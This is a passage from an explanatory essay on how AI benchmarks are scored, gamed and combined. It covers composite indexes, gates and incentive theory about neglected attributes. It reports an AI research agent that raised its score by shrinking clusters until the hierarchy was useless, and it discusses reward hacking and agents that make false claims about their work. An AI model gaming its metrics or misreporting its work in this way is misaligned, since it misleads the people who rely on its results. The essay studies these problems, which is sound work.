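Scores can also be wrong because the test contains errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After further human review, Epoch released a new version on June 12. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

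Gaming raises scores, but a wrong reference answer usually lowers them, because a model that solves the problem gets no credit. If models never match the wrong answers,

score = accuracy × (1 − share of wrong reference answers)

On a test where 10% of the reference answers are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% will score 81% and 72%. Correcting the answers raises both scores but doesn't change their order.

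FrontierMath's revision had much the same effect. Scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposted Epoch's announcements, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). This evidence from commercial models modestly supports Hardt's view. But it shows only that rankings stayed similar despite errors that affected every developer, whereas gaming may help some much more than others.

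Revisions can also make progress look larger than it is. If someone compares an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second, part of the apparent gain will come from the corrections. Epoch avoided this problem for some earlier models by retesting them on the new version.

Other benchmarks have similar limits. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Timothy Lee notes that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without gaming the test. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so their scores have been a poor measure of how much they improved.

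### What the evidence supports

**Scores are too high in absolute terms.** This is true of some models on some benchmarks, but the amount varies too much for readers to subtract a standard correction. On fresh arithmetic problems, inflation ranged from nothing to 8 points. Unequal practice had larger effects, but they count as inflation only if people take the score to show a broader ability than the one the model practised. Errors in a benchmark can make its scores too low, and may hide inflation from other causes.

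Gaming makes small leads in rankings unreliable. Inflation on GSM8K differed by up to 8 points between models, so a model could have led by several points there and still been worse at fresh problems. Larger leads are better evidence, although some of those between open models disappeared after the models had equal practice. No published test seems to compare inflation across developers for the leading commercial models of 2026.

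Not all AI progress is illusory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems, which had no published solutions to memorize. Models have also improved at paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's. The best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects at launch and 15.8% in a later update, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder puts the later figure at 16.1%, reached within eight months. Some of this gain may have come from better software around the models, but that would still be progress for a customer who gets the same software.

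The newer models also seem to help people work faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people one of two Claude models to use while trying to speed up a program. Those with the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The trial was small and covered only one task, but a memorized benchmark answer could not have produced the difference.

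The pace of progress is much less certain. METR estimated in early 2026 that Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but Timothy Lee reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Even without gaming, benchmarks may therefore show that models are improving but not how fast.

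## Kinds of evaluation that test several attributes

Evaluators can widen a test in two ways. They can cover more subjects with the same kind of score, for example by measuring accuracy in law, biology and programming. Or they can measure different qualities of the same work. For a model that answers legal questions, these might include:

- accuracy, or how often its answers are right
- calibration, or how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right
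- robustness, or whether its answer survives a rewording of the question
- reliability, or whether it succeeds on every try
- cost.

Testing a model on more subjects shows where it is strong. This is less useful for finding bad habits, because a model that makes up answers in law probably does so in biology too, and its accuracy in either subject won't reveal the habit.

Measuring a second attribute, such as cost, can distinguish systems that score the same on capability. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied on an index of capability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But Argon wrote more than twice as much text per task, and at its standard price each task cost $3.98, compared with $3.26 for Astra. A temporary discount cut Argon's cost to $1.99 per task, which made it cheaper than Astra until the discount ended.

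Robustness has to be tested separately. For example, the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis includes a benchmark that moves or rewords the options in a question, or negates the question, and checks whether the model's decision still holds.

### What a second quality reveals

AA-Omniscience is a good example because it measures two qualities on the same questions. The current version has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and what it calls the hallucination rate:

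accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (all questions − correct answers)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Only one model had higher accuracy, so a buyer who looked at accuracy alone would have had no warning of this. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

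To see what this means for a user, imagine two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One has Astra's hallucination rate and the other has Argon's. Of the remaining 400 questions, the first model gets 236 wrong and the second gets 16 wrong. If neither gives partial answers, the chance that an answer is right when the model offers one is

600 ÷ (600 + 236) ≈ 72% for the first model

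600 ÷ (600 + 16) ≈ 97% for the second.

Both models have an accuracy of 60%, but a user would have to check the first one's answers much more carefully.

Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed the usual way of grading for this kind of guessing. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one costs nothing, a model should attempt every question, and developers have a reason to train it to do so. AA-Omniscience therefore also has a net score, which adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer and leaves the score unchanged if the model declines. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect to gain

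p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from answering. This is positive only if p is above 1/2. The size of the penalty is a judgement about how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer cost nine points, a model would need to be more than 90% sure before answering.

A low hallucination rate means little by itself. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on one list from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless, so readers need to see accuracy as well.

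The net score combines the two qualities again, and different models can reach similar totals in different ways. On the same list, Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 67%, which means that about 24% of its answers were wrong. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 despite a lower accuracy of at most 65%, because fewer of its answers were wrong (at most about 21%).

### Profiles

The simplest way for evaluators to present several scores is a profile, which lists them side by side without combining them.

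The best-known early profile for language models is HELM, short for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2022. They tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarizing news articles. For each scenario they tried to measure seven attributes: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They could measure 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and attribute.

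HELM also tested the models on the same scenarios. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, so many pairs of models had hardly any scenarios in common. HELM raised the average to 96%.

Of the seven measures, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models, partly because HELM measured robustness and fairness as accuracy on altered versions of the same questions. More accurate models were better calibrated in some scenarios and worse calibrated in others, so the calibration scores added more information beyond accuracy than the robustness and fairness scores did.

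An evaluator who reports a profile doesn't have to decide how to weigh toxicity against accuracy. Readers decide instead, and a hospital and a games company may reasonably decide differently. But 98 results for each of 30 models is a lot to read, and a buyer still has to pick one. Even HELM's public leaderboard ranked models by a single figure, the average share of comparisons with other models that each one won.

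### Weighted composites

A composite index makes the trade-offs in advance. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, whose formula appeared earlier in the description of Humanity's Last Exam, gives a quarter of its weight to each of four categories. These are the weights that Artificial Analysis lists for its current version:

| Category | Benchmarks and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
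| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15% (accuracy 10%, avoiding hallucination 5%), HLE-Diamond 10% |

This is mainly a test of more subjects. AA-Briefcase does take account of how well a model analyses and presents its work, but avoiding hallucination is the only separate quality with a weight of its own. It contributes up to 5 points to the index:

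5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

GPT-6.2 Astra gets about 2 of these points and Gemini 4 Argon about 4.8. The difference of 2.75 points is larger than Astra's lead of about two points over Gemini 4 Carbon in third place, but Astra's other results easily made up for it. A reader who sees only that Astra came second on the index therefore can't tell how much it guesses.

A composite also requires a common scale. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which summarize how often one model's work beats another's, and these can be well over 1,000. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating was 126 points higher than Argon's, which is worth

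126 ÷ 2,000 × 15 ≈ 0.95 index points.

If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same improvement would count twice as much. The data don't determine which divisor is right, so the choice of scale acts like a second, less visible set of weights.

Different weights suit different users. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for single professions, with weights that depend on how often each capability appears in that profession's real tasks. Its index for finance and accounting gives 30% to multi-step office projects and 25% to business knowledge. Such weights are easier to defend than those of a general index of "intelligence".

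The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka publishes the category scores alongside the index, which shows differences that the total leaves out. Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0, from 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. A model that scored 26 in all four would have the same total but twice the science score. Gemini 4 Carbon took the overall lead in October although it came first on only four of the nine benchmarks and, as Artificial Analysis noted, did not lead in coding.

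Artificial Analysis (2026) leaves cost out of the index and reports the average cost, time and amount of output per task next to it, so its results are partly a composite and partly a profile. Readers can see, for example, that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the index at about 15% of the cost per task.

### An estimate of one underlying capability

A weighted average works best if every model has taken every test, which is rarely true over long periods. Developers don't run newer models on old benchmarks that have become too easy, and they never ran old models on the new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible total. A simple average of those scores would have favoured models that took easy tests.

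Their solution, which is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is to treat capability as a hidden quantity and estimate it from whatever scores exist. The method borrows from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. It predicts each score with the equation

score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a slope that says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

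σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The predicted score is 50% when a model's capability equals the difficulty, close to 100% when capability is much higher, and close to 0% when it is much lower.

The estimates come from the following steps:

1. The software sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. It calculates the predicted score for each of the 1,324 pairs of model and benchmark that have a real score.
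3. It adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to make the squared gaps between predicted and real scores as small as possible in total. A small penalty discourages extreme values.
4. It fixes the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The last step is necessary because many sets of numbers fit the data equally well. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Epoch converts the results to a more readable scale for the public index.

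A small example shows how the method compares models that have taken different sets of tests. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on it, so X's capability is about 1, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73. X then scores 50% on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also about 1. Model Y has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, so Y's capability is about 1 above that benchmark's difficulty, or about 2. The method predicts that Y would score σ(2) ≈ 88% on the easy benchmark.

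The same difference in capability can look large on one benchmark and small on another. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On WinoGrande, the equation predicts scores of 83% and 93%, a gap of 10 points. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, it predicts 40% and 66%, a gap of 26 points. Benchmarks whose difficulty is close to a model's capability are therefore the most informative about that model.

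One long scale also lets readers compare different years. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months.

The method's biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and chose it for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well, since the estimates closely tracked a separate measure, the length of task that models can complete. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google more on images.

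The estimate therefore captures what the benchmarks have in common and treats each model's special strengths as prediction errors. Those errors would make a useful profile if evaluators published them with the estimate. The profile would still mostly describe performance in different subjects, because a typical benchmark score is the share of tasks a model got right. The method can't estimate calibration or cost from data that include neither.

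### Gates

An average lets a high score on one attribute offset a low score on another, which is sometimes unacceptable. A medical assistant that is fast and cheap may still be too dangerous to use. A gate sets a minimum score on one attribute, which a system must meet whatever its other scores are.

The methods published by Artificial Analysis show that evaluators already use gates within individual tasks. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out office jobs in simulated business software. Each job has objectives for the model to achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. A model that achieves nine of ten objectives normally gets 90%, but it gets zero if it breaks a single guardrail. In FrontierCode, code gets zero if it fails any essential check, and in one legal benchmark, work gets zero if it contains a serious hallucination.

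These gates apply to each task, not to the whole system. A model that broke a guardrail in one task out of ten and did the others perfectly would still score 90%. A company that can't tolerate such mistakes would need another gate that limits how often they happen.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes gates for deciding whether someone may use an AI system for a particular purpose. The scheme would score the system from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and how easily auditors can check what it did. The authorities would set thresholds for each country and use. The basic rule is

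approve if every score ≥ its threshold; otherwise deny.

For uses that affect safety, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would have to clear the threshold too. If the threshold were 50, a system with a score of 55 and an interval from 47 to 63 would fail. Its developer could then improve the system or pay for more testing to narrow the interval.

The proposal comes from a single author and is not in use. Its risk score also needs clarifying. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so requiring a high risk score makes sense only if the scale is reversed and 100 is the safest. The underlying idea is familiar from other industries, though. For example, regulators can ground a mechanically sound aircraft because its documents are not in order.

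### One example under every rule

The choice of form can change which system ranks first. Suppose system A scores 95 for accuracy, 90 for robustness and 40 for calibration, and system B scores 72 for all three, where higher is better.

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three:

A: (95 + 90 + 40) ÷ 3 = 75

B: (72 + 72 + 72) ÷ 3 = 72

The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which penalizes uneven scores:

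A: ∛(95 × 90 × 40) ≈ 69.9

B: ∛(72 × 72 × 72) = 72

A statistical estimate also requires the difficulty of each test. If all three tests have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the best-fitting capability is the one whose predicted score equals the arithmetic mean, so A stays ahead. But suppose other systems' results show that the calibration test is much harder, and that a system with a capability of 0 would typically score 95, 90 and 40. A's scores match these exactly, while B's 72 on the calibration test outweighs its lower scores on the two easier tests, so B moves ahead.

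| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 95, 90, 40 | 72, 72, 72 | Depends on the reader |
| Arithmetic mean | 75 | 72 | A |
| Geometric mean | 69.9 | 72 | B |
| Minimum | 40 | 72 | B |
| Gate at 50 on each score | Fails | Passes | B |
| Capability estimate, equally hard tests | 1.10 | 0.94 | A |
| Capability estimate, hard calibration test | 0 | 1.07 | B |

None of these rules is correct for every purpose. A buyer who will check every answer may prefer A for its accuracy, but a buyer who must rely on the system's stated confidence should probably prefer B.

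The rules also give the developers different incentives. With a profile, A's developer would do best to work on whatever its customers look at, which might not be calibration. Under the arithmetic mean, a point on any test adds a third of a point to the overall score, so the developer should work on whichever test is easiest to improve. That may well be calibration, where A can still gain 60 points, but the rule gives calibration no extra weight.

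Under the geometric mean, an extra point for calibration raises A's result by about 0.58, compared with about 0.25 for an extra point for accuracy. Raising calibration from 40 to 44 would put A ahead of B.

If only the lowest score counts, then until A's calibration score reaches 90, level with robustness, its developer can improve the result only by working on calibration. B's three scores are equal, so its developer has the harder task of raising all three to improve the result.

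With a capability estimate, how much a point counts depends on the difficulty of the test. If the three tests are equally hard, every point counts the same, as in the arithmetic mean. If the calibration test is harder than the other two, a point on it raises A's estimate about five times as much as a point on accuracy, because A's accuracy is already on the flat part of the curve.

The gate gives A's developer a strong reason to raise calibration from 40 to 50 and no reason to go further. It doesn't reward B's developer for improving anything, and B would still pass if each of its scores fell to 50. The outcome then depends on how buyers choose among the systems that pass. If they use the arithmetic mean, A would return to first place with 78.3, and another point for calibration would count no more than a point for accuracy.

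## The argument that measuring more attributes weakens the incentive to game

Campbell and many of his contemporaries assumed that several imperfect indicators would cause less trouble than one. Economists and computer scientists have since worked out much of the reasoning behind this hope. Applied to AI benchmarks, it rests on four premises:

1. Developers have limited effort, so work on one attribute leaves less for the others.
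2. Attributes that nobody measures lose effort to attributes that earn a score.
3. Measuring a neglected attribute brings effort back to it.
4. Faking good results on several attributes at once costs more than faking them on one.

If all four are true, testing a model on more attributes gives its developer less to gain from gaming and more to gain from building a better model.

The argument covers two different problems, neglect and faking, and most of the theory is about neglect. A developer that neglects calibration because buyers look only at accuracy hasn't faked anything, although its accuracy score will mislead anyone who takes it as a sign of general quality. A developer that trains its model on leaked answers has faked its accuracy.

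### Paying teachers by test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts. One of their examples is the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to give up whatever the tests left out, such as encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

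In the simplest version, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. If the test is precise and the teacher should do some of both, the best reward for each unit of measured results is

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively, and d is the amount of effort on thinking skills that each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. The employer should therefore pay for what the pupils gain minus what they lose. In the full formula, the reward is also lower if the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.

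Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 and an extra hour on thinking skills is worth 12. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking skills, the best reward is 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −2, and the employer should not reward test results at all. But the two kinds of teaching may support each other. If an extra hour on basic skills leads the teacher to spend a quarter of an hour more on thinking skills, the best reward is 10 + 12 × 0.25 = 13.

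Whether developers put less effort into an unmeasured attribute thus depends on whether it competes with the measured ones. Accuracy and robustness in AI models probably compete very little, since HELM found them strongly correlated. Accuracy and speed compete more, because a model that reasons for longer often gets more answers right but keeps the user waiting. A benchmark that rewards only accuracy should therefore harm speed more than robustness.

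#### Why a fixed wage can be best

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result concerns a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the job is worthless if the builder ignores the unmeasured part. They also assume the builder will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner asks.

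Even a small bonus for punctuality ruins this arrangement. Only finishing sooner now earns the builder extra money, so they put all their effort into speed and none into detail. The homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage, even though finishing on time is valuable and easy to measure.

Commercial building contracts, by contrast, often reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder can't easily sacrifice it for speed. Similarly, factories that pay workers by the piece often monitor quality carefully. These examples support the premise that measuring a neglected attribute helps. They also suggest that checking quality makes it safer to reward speed.

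Some of the reasoning behind the fixed-wage result applies to AI. Many developers, like the builder, would presumably do some useful work without any reward for scores, and some important qualities, such as good judgement, are hard to measure. The result is still harder to apply to AI, because no single party sets the reward for a high score and so nobody can switch to the equivalent of a fixed wage. Evaluators have more control over what they measure than over how much depends on it.

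### Rewards that omit attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines a more extreme case, in which an AI system keeps maximizing a reward that counts only some of the attributes its designer cares about. The paper proves that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

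The example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, but limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares from exceeding 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total value of 18, and that none can fall below 0. At first, pursuing the reward raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four attributes reach 5. But the system continues to take resources from diversity and well-being until both are at 0. Revenue and engagement are then about 7.1 each, and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

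In this example, rewarding more attributes leads to a better final state. The total ends at 10 with one rewarded attribute, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four.

According to a second, less encouraging theorem, maximizing a reward that omits even one attribute eventually leaves the designer worse off by an arbitrarily large amount, under certain conditions. Roughly, these are that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. An evaluation that covers nine out of ten attributes is therefore not necessarily safe, because the outcome may depend on how bad the tenth can get.

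AI developers are unlikely to reach that point. They don't pursue scores without limit, and customers would reject a model that took a week to answer. The theorem is more useful for choosing what to measure than for predicting what will happen. It suggests prioritizing attributes that could become disastrously bad, even if they are hard to measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer can do well without rewarding every attribute at once. The designer can stop the system from changing the attributes left out of the reward. Alternatively, the designer can reward the attributes that would currently add the most value for the resources they use, and update the reward as the situation changes. The second method works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Somebody also has to monitor the unrewarded attributes to know when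 to change the reward.

### How much effort unmeasured attributes lose

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to an AI agent that has partly absorbed its designer's goals. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among several attributes, only some of which affect its score. The pull of each attribute on the agent is

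measured: λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true value

unmeasured: (1 − λ) × true value

Here λ, which Wang and Huang call the alignment gap, is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the score. At λ = 0 the agent would care only about true value, and at λ = 1 only about the score.

Their Proposition 1 covers the cases in between. If the evaluation omits at least one attribute, the agent puts no more effort into any omitted attribute than the designer would want, and usually less. The same effort could always have produced more total value. The proof assumes that effort is limited, that the agent responds to its evaluation, and that extra effort on an attribute has diminishing returns.

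The paper also defines a distortion index for each attribute:

distortion index = pull ÷ true value

Among attributes that are equally valuable and equally easy to improve, those with a higher index get more effort. Unmeasured attributes all have the lowest index, 1 − λ. An attribute with an index below 1 can still get too much effort if the other attributes' indexes are even lower, so Wang and Huang go too far in treating an index below 1 as a sign of too little effort.

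#### An example with four attributes

Suppose a developer, in place of the AI agent, has one unit of effort to divide among four equally valuable attributes. Output on each is the square root of the effort put into it, so doubling the output takes four times the effort. Total value is highest when the developer puts 0.25 into each attribute, which gives 4 × √0.25 = 2.

Now suppose that 80% of the developer's motivation comes from the score. Each unmeasured attribute has a pull of 0.2, and a measured attribute with a reward weight of 1 has a pull of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. With square-root output, the developer divides effort in proportion to the square of the pull:

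effort = pull² ÷ sum of all the squared pulls

If the evaluator measures only one attribute, that attribute gets 1 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.893 of the effort and each of the others gets 0.04 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.036. The total value is about 1.51.

When the evaluator adds attributes, each new one may bring its own reward of 1, or all the measured attributes may share a single reward of 1.

| Attributes measured | Total value, reward of 1 for each | Effort on each unmeasured attribute | Total value, reward of 1 shared | Effort on each unmeasured attribute |
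|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 0.036 | 1.51 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.019 | 1.79 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.013 | 1.92 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 2.00 | none left | 2.00 | none left |

Total value rises either way, which supports measuring more attributes, but the effect on the unmeasured attributes differs greatly between the two cases. When each new measure brings its own reward, effort moves from the unmeasured attributes to the growing number of well-rewarded ones. Output on the fourth attribute falls from 0.19 to 0.11 as the evaluator goes from measuring one attribute to three. A user who mainly needs that attribute would have been better off with the narrower test.

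When the attributes share one reward, each new measure weakens the pull of those already measured, from 1 to 0.6 and then to about 0.47. The pull of the unmeasured attributes stays at 0.2, so they lose less. (With two measured attributes, each has a distortion index of only 0.6 but gets 0.45 of the effort, far more than the ideal 0.25.)

Both situations occur in AI. A new benchmark with its own leaderboard and publicity adds to what developers can win. A new component in a composite index takes its weight from the others, so it divides the existing reward, unless the addition draws more attention to the index. The example therefore supports adding attributes to an evaluation that people already follow rather than creating a separate benchmark.

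The weights matter too. If the evaluator measures all four attributes but gives 70% of the shared reward to one and 10% to each of the others, the total value is about 1.77, slightly less than when two attributes share the reward equally. A measure that nobody rewards, such as a score in a profile that buyers ignore, has no effect on effort in this model.

#### What the example leaves out

If the evaluator measured nothing, the developer would follow its own motivation, divide its effort equally and produce the full value of 2. This corresponds to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. It looks attractive here because the example fixes total effort at 1 whatever the reward. In reality, the prospect of a high score may make a developer work harder. If the developer would put in less than about 0.57 units of effort without a reward, rewarding a single attribute would be better than rewarding nothing,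 because it would bring out one full unit of effort.

Even when effort is limited, neglected attributes can improve over time, because AI developers' budgets have grown quickly. In the example with one measured attribute, a developer with seven units of effort would spend 0.25 units on each unmeasured attribute, as much as an ideal developer with one unit would. The model would improve on every attribute, but less than it could have on the unmeasured ones.

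Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a measured attribute can also improve an unmeasured one, which reduces the distortion. But they expect some neglect to remain as long as part of what matters is not closely tied to anything the evaluation measures.

### From AI agents to developers

Wang and Huang's model describes an AI agent, so applying it to a company is an analogy. An agent's designer can often inspect the reward model, the program that scores the agent's behaviour in training, and calculate how much it rewards each attribute. Nobody has comparable figures for how much buyers and investors reward a benchmark score. People in a company also have different aims, so λ may differ between the research team and the marketing department.

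The economic theory can be applied to developers more directly. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model an AI company that decides how much to spend on training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after a benchmark's designer has announced how much each question counts. For a single question, the best weight is

weight = value × x ÷ (x + r × s)

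where x is how easily the company can improve its result, s is the variance due to chance and r is the company's aversion to risk. If value, x and r are all 1, a variance of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.8 and a variance of 3 gives a weight of 0.25. The reasoning is that a company will hesitate to invest in a result that depends heavily on luck.

This complicates the case for measuring more attributes. Qualities that benchmarks tend to omit, such as judgement on long projects, are often expensive to test and hard to measure without noise. Under the formula, they should get some weight, but less than their importance alone would suggest.

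Haupt and colleagues also estimated the cost of improving a small model's results on thousands of existing benchmark questions. Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest method for 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35.4%, and more pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text) for 14.3%. The median cost was $8,500 for questions where fine-tuning was cheapest and $250,000 for those where pretraining was. A benchmark that counts every question equally therefore gives a company reason to concentrate on whatever fine-tuning can improve.

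That evidence concerns the effort needed to raise scores. It doesn't show what companies did, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. The formula also counts any gain in the score as a real gain and gives more weight to questions on which scores are easy to raise. But some scores are easy to raise because a model can learn the question format, as the equal-practice experiments showed for multiple-choice tests. A designer who used the formula without first lowering the value of such questions would reward gaming.

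### Whether measuring an attribute restores effort

Manheim (2023) makes the practical case for diversified measures in *Building less-flawed metrics*. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's results, the school has a reason to cut science, art and physical education, which count for nothing. Even a crude measure of a neglected subject can reduce this pressure. The number of hours of art classes would be a poor measure of how well pupils paint, but counting them would make a school less likely to abolish the classes.

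But a crude measure may still encourage the wrong kind of effort. The school could keep its art hours and use them for supervised homework. In AI, an evaluator who counted how often a model expresses uncertainty might get a model that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer. A calibration test is better because it compares the model's confidence with its results.

Restoring effort also doesn't guarantee that every attribute will improve. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that was supposed to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent raised its main score, a measure of how well the items in each cluster belonged together, simply by making the clusters smaller and smaller. Many clusters at the deeper levels ended up containing a single item, and the hierarchy was useless.

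The researchers limited the number of levels and added another measure of whether people could use the clusters. The agent then had to satisfy three criteria, but it never met all three at once in more than 150 attempts across 15 runs. The researchers concluded that tuning could not resolve the conflict between the criteria. The extra measures stopped a useless result from looking like a success, but a developer facing such a conflict may have more reason to fake one of the results.

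### Whether faking several attributes costs more

The simplest argument is that measuring more attributes makes gaming less profitable. Suppose a top score on a single-attribute evaluation is worth 100 to a developer and faking it costs 30, for a profit of 70. If the evaluator divides the same reward equally among four attributes, each is worth 25. If each attribute also requires a separate trick costing 30, faking any one of them loses 5.

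Dividing the reward also makes honest work less profitable. Suppose honestly improving the first attribute costs 60 and brings in 20 from satisfied customers on top of the reward. Under the single-attribute evaluation, the developer would earn 100 + 20 − 60 = 60, which is less than it would earn by faking. With four attributes, it would earn 25 + 20 − 60 = −15, so it would neither fake the result nor improve the model. Honest improvement becomes the better choice only if faking costs more or real quality earns more.

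If a developer can fake all four attributes with one trick for a total of 30, its profit is back to 70. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects does nothing to prevent cheating if pupils can cheat on all the tests in the same way. He adds that evaluators have to work out how people might game each new measure, and that a complicated combination of measures can make gaming harder to work out for evaluators as well as for the people they are testing.

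#### Independent checks

Several measures can also make faking easier to detect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) analyses AI agents that can make false claims about their work. If each of K independent checks catches a false claim with probability s, and being caught by any one of them makes the claim unprofitable, then

share of claims that can be profitably false ≤ (1 − s)ᴷ

If each check misses half of the false claims (s = 0.5), three checks that miss claims independently let 12.5% through. But if all three miss the same claims, the second and third add nothing, and half still get through.

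The formula applies to several checks of one claim, but an evaluation of several attributes may check each claim only once. Measuring a model's cost doesn't help an evaluator find out whether the model memorized its answers. A robustness test that rewords the questions might, because a model that had memorized the original wording could do worse on the new one. Measuring more attributes therefore helps to expose faking only when a false result on one attribute can be detected from the results on another.

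Independence also matters when several scores measure the same capability. In the earlier regressional example, a one-point lead in score implied an expected capability lead of only 0.25 after gaming. Averaging four such scores with independent errors would reduce the error variance from 3 to 0.75 and, with the capability variance still at 1, raise the expected lead to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.57

But developers that game one benchmark may well game the others. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average's error variance would be about 1.9 and the expected lead only 0.35. Four partly gamed scores would still be better than one, but by much less than if the errors were independent.

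### A few measures of different things

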